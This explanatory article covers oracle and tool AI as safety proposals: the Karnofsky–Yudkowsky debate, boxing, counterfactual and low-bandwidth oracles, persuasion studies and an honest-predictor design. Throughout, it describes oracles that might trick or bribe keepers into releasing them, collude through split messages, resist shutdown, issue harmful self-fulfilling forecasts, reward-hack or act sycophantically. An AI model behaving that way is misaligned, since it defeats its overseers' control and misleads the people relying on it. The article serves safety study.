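# Oracle AI and tool AI: restricting advanced AI to answering questions

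## What oracle AI and tool AI are

Oracle AI and tool AI are two proposals for making very capable artificial intelligence safer by limiting it to giving information. An oracle AI affects the world only by answering questions. A tool AI works out options and shows them to a user, without aiming to bring about any outcome by showing them. Under either proposal, people read the output, decide what to do, and do it themselves. Most writers on the subject have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but the definitions also apply to a pocket calculator or a chatbot.

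Both proposals respond to a worry about agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions to reach a goal. Theorists usually express the goal as a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number that the agent tries to maximise. In practice, developers often instil goals less directly through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Either way, someone has to specify what counts as success, and it is easy to do this badly. Suppose a health ministry asks an agent to end an epidemic and measures success by the number of reported cases. The agent could bring that number to zero by closing the testing centres, and a skilful agent may be more likely to find this strategy than a clumsy one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, gives the example of an AI rewarded for human smiles, which could collect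 its reward by wiring people's faces into position.

Even a well-chosen final goal can create a problem, because almost any final goal gives an agent reason to pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining computing power or staying switched on. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past the human level, lists resistance to shutdown among these instrumental goals. An agent assigned to end an epidemic has a reason to stop the ministry from switching it off halfway, because it can't finish the job once it is off. The alternative is to have the AI only explain how to end the epidemic and leave people to carry out the plan.

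In 2008 Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, was already writing about people who kept reinventing the idea of an oracle AI. He mostly thought they had underrated the problem, but he added in the comments under his post that the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the idea seriously, so he went back to it every year or so to ask how much safety it would add. Bostrom had suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who gave money to the institute, debated the idea over one call and six weeks of e-mail. Two texts from 2012 settled the vocabulary. *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom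 (2012), examined ways of controlling an oracle. In May of that year Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. Its second objection, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), contrasted tools with agents. LessWrong credits him with coining the term "tool AI".

### Bostrom's four types

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of notes for readers of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reviews the four types of advanced AI he distinguished: oracle, genie, sovereign and tool. Each would respond differently to the request "end this epidemic".

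The oracle might reply with a vaccine candidate and the districts to vaccinate first, and nothing more happens until somebody at the ministry acts on the reply. The genie treats the request as a command. It orders the doses, books the clinics, finishes the job and waits for the next command. The sovereign has an open-ended mandate, so it would keep working after the last patient had recovered, watching for new outbreaks and perhaps buying up farms where viruses tend to cross from animals to people. The tool shows several plans with the expected deaths and costs of each, and if the ministry rules out closing schools, it recalculates.

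These types overlap. A genie whose owner only asks it questions is in effect an oracle, and an oracle can give step-by-step instructions for whatever the genie would have done. *Oracle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, classes oracles as a subtype of genie. Bostrom concluded, in Grace's summary, that the types hardly differ in what they ultimately make possible. They do differ in which precautions suit them. An oracle's keepers can cut it off from everything except a text channel, which is hard to do with a machine that runs clinics.

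The tool fits awkwardly into this list. The terms oracle, genie and sovereign describe how much a system does, but Bostrom defines a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16* (2014), the next instalment of Grace's notes. That definition concerns how the system works internally, whereas the definition of an oracle restricts only its output. One machine can therefore be both, and Bostrom allowed for oracles without goals as well as oracles that are full agents permitted only to answer questions.

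### Karnofsky's definitions

Karnofsky defined a tool more precisely by comparing it with an agent. Both programs first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given existing data D. For the epidemic, P might be lives saved, D the case records and medical literature, and A a vaccination plan. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user. The summary covers what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score highly on P.

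Karnofsky had already written the tool out as a few lines of code in his e-mails to Tallinn. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule. It then goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, and scores that outcome. The last line reports the action with the best score. If that line executed the action instead, the program would be an agent. Karnofsky inferred that programmers can build the tool without building the agent wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this separation. His intuition was that general intelligence would allow it too, but he admitted that he did not hold this view with high confidence.

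The scoring rule in the code is called a "utility function", even though the program supposedly has no goals. The function ranks actions that the user might take, and nothing in the program ranks the reports it could display. The program shows the highest-scoring plan and stops, without considering whether displaying a different plan would save more lives. For this reason, Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something, and he saw no reason to expect deception from it. Yudkowsky disputed this in a reply the same year.

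This is also why Karnofsky refused to treat his tool as another kind of oracle. He found two pictures of oracle AI in the literature. In one, the makers confine an AI with dangerous goals to a "box", where it can only converse, and hope to force good answers out of it. In the other, they give it a utility function so carefully designed that it "wishes" to answer helpfully, which he suspected would be as hard as making an AI benevolent outright. A tool, as he conceived it, needs neither confinement nor a wish to help. It may misread a question and rank a poor plan first, but it has no motive to do so. He complained that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an oracle is an agent in a box. Their definition does not require this, only that the AI do nothing in the world except answer questions. But some of their precautions do seem to assume it, because they guard against an oracle that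 wins over its keepers, and such an oracle presumably has a goal of its own.

### Hard cases

Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The word "goal" is more useful in a narrow sense, in which a system has goals to the extent that it selects its outputs for what they will bring about, and finds another way when something blocks the first. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16* used a broader sense, arguing that Maps has the goal of arranging pixels on a screen to show the shortest route and is indifferent to everything else. Karnofsky had already conceded that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions. But by that standard a falling stone has goals too, and having goals is no longer a reason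 to fear a system.

Another reader in the same discussion imagined a service, used by thousands of drivers at once, that gives different people different routes to spread out the traffic and learns from their phones which recommendations worked. Each driver still sees only a suggestion. But in Karnofsky's first step, A was something the user might do, whereas here A is the pattern of recommendations itself, so displaying A also executes it. Tool and agent differed only in the second step, so in this case there is no difference between them. The reader worried that if the service does not count failures to arrive, it may learn to favour a road on which people crash. A service that simply told every driver which road looked fastest would not be steering anybody, though it would also cause jams, perhaps worse ones.

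A robot car is easier to classify, since it may use the same route planner but also turns the wheels. Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting. Companies have since built fleets of driverless taxis. A car that takes a destination, drives there and waits is still only a narrow genie. One of Grace's readers classed self-driving cars as sovereigns, but that seems too strong, because the fact that a system acts tells us little by itself about how far its goals reach.

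A chatbot that runs its own searches can still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. His tool takes its data as fixed, but he made an exception for a small set of safe actions chosen beforehand, such as querying Google. If it needed more than that, the tool should explain what data it proposed to collect and why. Its developers could drop particular checks on such proposals once the proposals had proved reliable. How long the chatbot remains a tool depends on what "searching" comes to include. Fetching a web page changes almost nothing outside the machine, but filling in a form on that page may book a flight. Tallinn had raised an extreme version of this concern by telephone, asking how anyone could be sure that the work of finding an answer would itself be harmless, and would not turn the whole planet into computing hardware to answer one hard question.

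The two-step definitions also do not cover how chatbots are trained. Developers commonly train them in part by reinforcement learning on human ratings of their replies, which rewards them for a reader's approval. Even if such a chatbot has access only to a text window, its training has favoured replies for their effect on readers.

Some coding systems ask for approval at each step. The system proposes a change to a program, and when a developer presses a key, it makes the change, runs the tests and proposes the next one. This resembles what Grace lists as a genie with a preview, a machine that describes what it will do before doing it. The system remains a tool to the extent that the developer reads each proposal and decides whether to accept it. A developer who has approved two hundred proposals in an afternoon has probably stopped doing so.

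Tallinn pointed out how little code it would take to remove the developer from the process. He imagined a "master program" that repeatedly queries an oracle for the next packet of data to send to the internet in pursuit of some measurable aim, such as minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Engineers now use the term "scaffold" for ordinary code of this kind, which surrounds a model and controls when it is called and how its output is used. The oracle still only answers questions, but the oracle and the program together are an agent. When Tallinn asked whether this conversion would be rather trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely."

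Genewein and colleagues reach a similar result without a loop. They argue that a question answerer that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent, though its actions are text and it has less influence over events than most agents. People act on its answers, and those actions shape the questions they ask next, so an answer can affect the oracle's later inputs. Genewein and colleagues also hold that high ability can in theory exist without agency. The two claims are compatible only if "agent" has a thin sense, covering anything whose outputs feed back into its inputs, and a thick sense that requires long-range goals. Google Maps is an agent in the thin sense, and people don't worry about it. But an oracle that is an agent only in the thin sense can still influence the world, whether or not it has any use for that influence.

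Much of the disagreement over "tool" and "agent" comes from treating three questions as one: whether the system acts, meaning that its output changes things without a person deciding in between; whether it has goals, meaning that it selects outputs for what they will bring about; and whether its developers trained it on the effects of its outputs. Grace separated the first two by placing Bostrom's types along different axes for human oversight and goal-directedness. Her example of an "autonomous tool" was an AI that keeps reading scientific papers and writing good popular books, unsupervised and without aiming at any outcome.

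| System | Does it act? | Does it have goals? | Did developers train it on effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it | No | No | No |
| Route service that learns from its drivers | In effect, on traffic as a whole | Yes, smoother traffic | Yes |
| Robot car | Yes | Yes, narrow ones | Depends on the maker |
| Chatbot that searches | Only by searching | Open to dispute | Usually, through readers' ratings |
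| Coding system that asks approval | As far as approval is a formality | Yes, within the task | Usually, through tests of its code |
| Grace's autonomous tool | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

Developers can answer only one of the three questions, the one about training, from their own records. Whether the system acts depends partly on what its users connect it to, which they may change at any time. Whether it has goals is even harder to determine, because a system rewarded for certain effects may not pursue them, and it may acquire goals that nobody meant to reward.

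## Keeping an oracle safe when its answers can do harm

Because a system's goals are hard to determine, a careful operator might plan for the worst. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered how people could get useful answers from an oracle that might have its own goals and be far more intelligent than they are. They reviewed capability control, which limits what the AI can do or say; motivational control, which shapes what it aims at; and checks on its answers.

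### Isolation, short answers and resets

The most obvious form of capability control is to lock the machine in a room with a single text channel and no network connection. This stops it from copying itself elsewhere, moving money or operating equipment, but people still act on its answers.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) presents a simple model of the problem. The oracle picks one output from a list, and at least one item on the list would eventually lead people to release the oracle, whether through trickery, bribery, blackmail or an answer whose side effects only appear later. Release earns the highest reward, so an oracle clever enough to find that item will choose it, however well it is confined. The model is deliberately pessimistic, since nobody knows whether such an output exists for real keepers. But in informal games where one person plays the confined AI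 and another its keeper, the keeper has agreed to release the AI surprisingly often.

Restricting an oracle to short answers leaves less room for a harmful message. If it can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", one answer can hardly contain a scheme. But twenty answers allow 3^20 different messages, or about 3.5 billion, which is more than enough to encode any string of six letters. That is still very little text, but no one knows how much a harmful message needs. Users can also get around the limit. Someone who wants a long program can ask whether each of its binary digits is 1, one question at a time, until they have all of it.

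The keepers can also restore the machine to its original state after each question. Without a memory, it can't win a keeper's trust over several weeks or spread a plan across many answers, though the keepers have to give up follow-up questions. But the keepers still remember what it told them, so its answers can affect its later inputs. Identical copies might also coordinate without memory, each working out what the others would say.

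### Rules, feedback and indifference

Confinement would matter less if programmers could control the oracle's motivations. They might give it a rule to tell the truth and to influence people only by informing them. But the exception for informing people would let the oracle mislead them by choosing which facts to include. Asked to compare two vaccines, it could list every side effect of one and only the benefits of the other, and every sentence would be true. To forbid this, programmers would have to define a fair selection of facts for every subject anyone might ask about.

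Rules do work to some extent on present chatbots. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The models substantially raised or lowered belief in the theory, depending on which side they were told to argue. Telling them to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracies. But the models were following instructions both with and without this rule, so it gives much less assurance about an oracle that has reasons to break it.

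Training on feedback replaces the written rule with human ratings, as with chatbots. On hard questions, raters may favor answers that only look good. An oracle with a hidden aim would also have good reason to answer well for as long as the ratings continue.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered making the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers. It would compose each answer as if no one would ever read it, so it would gain nothing by wording the answer to sway a reader. Indifference is a much narrower goal than benevolence and perhaps easier to define mathematically. Programmers would still have to implement it correctly, and it covers only the answer's effect on readers, so an indifferent oracle could still seek more computing power.

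### Test questions and second opinions

Keepers who can't shape the oracle's goals can at least test its answers. Suppose they check a thousand answers picked at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.3%. That would be a good result for a search engine, but it is less reassuring if the oracle could achieve its goal with a single false answer. An oracle that lies once in ten thousand answers would pass the same test about 90% of the time, and it could save the lie for the most important question. The calculation also covers only questions the keepers can check, and an oracle may be able to tell which those are.

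Asking several oracles the same question helps if they would fail in different ways. *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on Bostrom's book, lists this as a possible way to verify an answer. But oracles with similar code and data may make the same mistakes, and oracles with the same goal may give the same false answer without communicating.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found their review of these methods discouraging, but still judged that making an oracle safe is strictly easier than making an unrestricted AI safe. This seems right, because anything that would make an unrestricted AI safe should also work on an oracle, and the oracle's keepers can also isolate it, keep its answers short and reset it. But this doesn't show that anyone can make an oracle safe.

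### Forecasts that come true because someone announced them

An oracle can do harm even if it never lies and its only goal is accuracy. Suppose a bank has nervous depositors. If the oracle keeps silent or forecasts a 10% chance of failure, the depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it forecasts a 99% chance, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Either forecast is accurate once made.

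Suppose the keepers score the oracle by squared error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. Forecasters like this rule because honesty earns the best expected score when the forecast cannot affect the event, but here it can. A forecast of 10% has an expected error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A forecast of 99% has an expected error of 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099, about nine times smaller. An oracle that chooses its forecasts to get the best score will therefore forecast 99% and cause the run on the bank.

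A self-fulfilling prediction like this gets past most of the precautions above. The answer is short and true, and the machine would give it again after a reset. Several oracles with the same scoring rule would agree on it, and anyone who reviewed the records later would see accurate forecasts. Whether a real system would behave this way depends on whether it considers the effect of its own announcement, which a pure predictor without goals might not do.

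### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, the set-up hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone sees its answer.

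The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, S scores the accuracy of the answer, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by stating the value it would expect F to have in an erasure. Depositors can't react to a forecast they never see, so in an erasure the bank has a 10% chance of failing whatever the oracle wrote. A forecast of 99% now has an expected squared error of 0.88, against 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. The oracle therefore writes 10%, which is also what people read when there is no erasure. The oracle also gains nothing by persuading people to release it, because an answer that reaches a reader earns no reward. This assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scorer or influence when erasures happen.

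The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. After a public forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the figure in the forecast. A company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the public ones. An oracle scored on its public forecasts could have announced 10.5 for that company and been exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would also have raised the company's profit by 75%.

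Users of a counterfactual oracle must also go without an answer whenever an erasure occurs. They can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if these happen once in a hundred questions, ten thousand questions produce only about a hundred training examples. The automatic system must be able to score the answer, so if the question is whether a treatment works, doctors have to try the treatment even when nobody has seen the oracle's answer.

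Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a fixed list of answers that its operators believe are harmless. People can then act on the answer and judge the results, so it doesn't need to be scored automatically. A funder who wants to know which research project is most promising could fund the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

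The oracle must be designed to maximize only the reward for its next answer, or it might string harmless answers together into a harmful message. Using two oracles can bring back this danger. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so that identifying one takes ten binary digits, but the keepers don't trust messages longer than five digits. They could ask each oracle for half the digits. But if they can't verify one half before they request the other, the oracles can collude, each supplying part of a message that gets both of them released.

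A fixed list of answers doesn't protect the bank, though, because "It will fail" is short enough to be on any such list. According to Armstrong and O'Rorke, the worst questions to ask a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

### Which answers people can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify, and *From Superintelligence* notes that even an untrustworthy oracle might supply these. The clearest examples are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was available in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and the company announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that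 a proof that passes Lean's checker establishes its statement "without any need to read the proof itself". This is close to ideal for an oracle that may be untrustworthy, because its operators could run the checker, delete the proof and keep only the verdict, without anyone reading what the oracle wrote.

The checker's verdict covers only the exact statement it received. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), but the papers state that infinitely many exist. People also tend to want to understand a result, not just know that it is true. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as raw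 research data and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Those groups have to read the proofs, so an oracle's wording would still reach people.

Outside mathematics, checking an oracle's answers is slower and less certain. A trial can show whether a vaccine it designed works, but the trial takes months and exposes volunteers to whatever the vaccine contains. Other questions have no test at all. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement before the discussions was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

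Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on these pairs rose to 77%, while the best AI model matched the human labels 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten percentage points. Human judgement is the only available standard, so nobody can check whether the humans or the model were right. If an oracle proposed a way to make its successor safe, its operators would face much the same problem, and their decision could depend heavily on how convincing the oracle made the proposal sound.

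### How far text alone can persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

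The same experiments offer some support for short answers. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, its lead over them disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. It was still about as persuasive as the debaters were after extra coaching, when they shifted people's views by nearly 10 points. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, also found that an AI kept at least half its effect when its replies were roughly half as long. Dropping the instruction to persuade made no detectable difference as long as the AI could still supply facts and counterarguments, so an oracle could change its readers' minds without being instructed to.

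Forbidding conversation should also help. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. But keepers may not notice when an oracle misleads them. In the same experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that it had made things up. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but keepers could act on an oracle's advice before its influence faded.

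Persuasion seems to be much weaker when it has to stay hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups with different chatbots. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world.

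This is fairly reassuring about elections, where most people don't seek out political arguments with chatbots. But an oracle's keepers have asked for its view on the matter it may try to influence, and they will read the reply closely. The experiments also tested current models on members of the public, so they can't show how a trained keeper would fare against the far more capable system that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind.

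### Power for whoever asks the questions

Even if the precautions work and the oracle answers honestly without trying to influence anyone, people might still misuse it, a point *Superintelligence 15* attributes to Bostrom. According to *From Superinelligence*, he thought an oracle would be a source of great power and might give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. He saw only limited protection against foolish use. A government could ask which of its opponents' defences would fail first, and a counterfactual oracle would be no more likely to withhold that answer than a forecast of next month's infections.

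One variant in Bostrom's book is an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts disastrous consequences. A reader in the discussion of Grace's notes wanted an AI that could refuse a genocidal command, and took this as a reason to allow it some autonomy. But such an oracle has to predict what people will do with its answer and choose its reply accordingly, which the counterfactual design is meant to prevent. The alternative is to restrain the oracle's owner. Another reader thought that rival groups would have to control the AI jointly, like officers who can launch a nuclear missile only by acting together, but asked how anyone could know that everyone sharing control was honest.

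## Whether a powerful question answerer needs goals of its own

Most of the precautions in the previous section guard against an oracle that has aims of its own. They would matter much less if a system could answer hard questions without aiming at anything. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky argues that this is possible, on three premises:

1. Working out the best action and carrying it out are separate steps.
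2. Reporting the best action to the user doesn't maximise anything, so the program has no motive to deceive.
3. Nearly all existing software works this way, or can easily be set to.

He concluded that general AI could work this way too, and that people should expect it to. Even Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

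Karnofsky thought such a tool could also help with safety research. Before giving an agent a utility function, researchers could ask the tool what an agent with that function would do. This might make earlier theories of how to build a benevolent agent unnecessary. He conceded that some routes to general AI, such as copying a human mind into software without understanding how it works, would rule out a tool. But they would mostly rule out designing an agent's utility function as well.

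### Searching for an answer

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it could compute far too many things and has to pick the few that lead to an answer. Karnofsky found this vague, since Google Maps also picks out good answers and nobody thinks it has goals.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that Karnofsky's sketch of a tool scored every possible action, which no program can do for a hard problem. Even a route planner has to use shortcuts, and finding shortcuts that work can take original research. Anyone can check a solution to a Rubik's Cube by counting the moves, but it took researchers about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on their work would have to do computer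 science research and write its own programs, so its "calculation" would be a long series of decisions about what to try next.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom saw two dangers in a search this powerful. First, it might find a plan that scores well but does harm the user never thought to exclude. He described an experiment in which researchers had a search program design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit was a crude radio that picked up its signal from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. That was harmless, but a search for the fastest way to end an epidemic might select a vaccine with a slow side effect that the scoring rule leaves out. Second, a program clever enough to plan its own search might conclude that more computing power would improve its results, and plan to get it.

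Karnofsky's tool has some protection against the second danger, because it works from fixed data and needs permission to collect more. He gave a similar answer to people who expected general AI to come from a program that would rewrite its own code and become an agent. He said the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of ability, and produce another tool. He also thought that software able to improve itself this much would already be a powerful tool, so people could get its advice before letting it rewrite itself.

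These limits seem reasonable if programmers can enforce them on software that writes its own programs. But they don't address harmful plans. A person still has to notice what is wrong with a plan, and relies on the report to do so.

### Writing the report

In Karnofsky's code, the report is a single line at the end, but Yudkowsky thought that implementing this line was an unsolved problem. If the chess computer Deep Blue advises you to move a pawn, the true explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by looking at the sequence whether the protein will even fold into the right shape. Laboratory tests might settle that question, but people can't test every plan before acting on it.

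The obvious remedy is to have the tool choose an explanation that its user will understand. The tool must then predict how the user would react to different explanations and select one on that basis. This means it chooses its report to maximise something, which contradicts Karnofsky's second premise.

Yudkowsky used an example from a LessWrong reader to show what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the forecast proves accurate. Rewarding the tool for leaving users with accurate beliefs would not rule out this reply, because the forecast causes the death it predicts. If the tool were scored on good outcomes, it could raise its score by telling users falsehoods that lead them to act well. If it were scored on users'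 happiness, it might persuade them to take drugs.

Karnofsky answered in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. He imagined an efficient approximation to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it with a fixed routine, and use another fixed routine to answer questions about its effects. Neither routine would have a utility function. People would study the policy, adjust the program until the results looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. Karnofsky thought that learning from experiments like this would be faster and safer than trying to prove a design safe before running it.

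A fixed routine avoids the problem in the cheapest-cure example, since it doesn't select its words for their effect on the patient. But it still has to leave things out. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program without information that the music matters may not mention the loss, and a program that lists every effect of a plan will never finish. Google Maps can use a fixed display because its designers know what drivers want to see, but nobody can design a display in advance for every question people might ask a general AI.

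Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about how well people understand existing software. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's contest for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out and had used them to improve it.

Yudkowsky's objections show that a system does not become safe just because its programmers leave out the step that acts. They don't show that a safe tool is impossible, and he didn't claim it was. He allowed that someone might build a superhuman planner whose reasoning people could read, though he expected this to be hard.

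### How developers build AI now

Karnofsky's premise about existing software was doubtful even in 2012. Yudkowsky observed that computers reallocate their memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval. Trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People notice the programs that show them options, but most code acts without showing them any.

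Four years later, Karnofsky had changed his mind about much of this. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he recalled once thinking that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about advanced AI. He now thought no field had the relevant expertise. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that he had seen no AI researchers use the distinction to criticise Bostrom's book.

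He had also learned more about how developers train AI. With reinforcement learning, it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a program reached its conclusions. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

Current chatbots provide evidence for part of this concern. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace unintended goals to two stages of training. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. Training on human ratings then rewards it for winning approval. One result is sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Bengio and colleagues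 cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others, which found that sycophantic AI weakens people's intentions to treat others well and makes them more dependent on it.

A chatbot can be sycophantic without planning to please anyone. It may simply have learned that agreeable replies earn good ratings. Although it only talks, its training has taught it to tell people what they want to hear. Karnofsky's second premise therefore fails for chatbots trained this way, whether or not they have goals in the fuller sense.

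### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation LawZero, propose to remove both influences. Their design centres on a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

The first change is to the training data. In 2025, the Flat Earth Society's website stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. An ordinary language model would learn to produce sentences like this one. The Predictor's data would instead record that the society made the claim, which is true whether or not the claim is. If a robot in a novel pleads not to be switched off, the data would likewise record that an author wrote the plea, so the Predictor would have to explain it rather than imitate it. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations would count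 as facts.

During training, the Predictor must also assess whether each claim is true, because its truth could explain why somebody made it. If doctors in many countries report that a drug lowers fever, the simplest explanation may be that it does. Users can then ask how likely it is that the drug works, rather than what a doctor would say about it.

The Predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad range of possible explanations and updating on the data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates these probabilities regardless of the effects its answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

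To keep the Predictor honest, developers must never train it on the effects of its deployed answers. They can't reward it for good results. They also can't select the version that made fewer errors in use, because it might have done so by influencing events. They may include what happened as ordinary observations in the data for a later version. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, as it forecasts anything else.

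In the nervous bank example from the previous section, a forecast of 10% and a forecast of 99% would each prove accurate. The Predictor can work out that both are self-consistent, and the scaffold then chooses between them by a written rule, such as picking the forecast with the lower risk of harm. The rule still favors some outcomes over others, but it is written in code that people can read.

The scaffold also has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the probability p of some specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then compares the log-odds of the two, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the probability is 0.1% if the scaffold withholds the answer and 1% if it releases it. The log-odds rise from about −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of 2.3. If the designers have set the limit on this increase at 1, the scaffold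 withholds the answer.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor

The guardrail depends on the same Predictor whose answers it checks. Real training will never match the Bayesian posterior exactly, and a Predictor might happen to make just those errors that let harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. They prove that

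P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The definitions of R_shell and C_bad group all possible Predictors into bands with similar scores on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, so the share across all bands can't be higher than that either.

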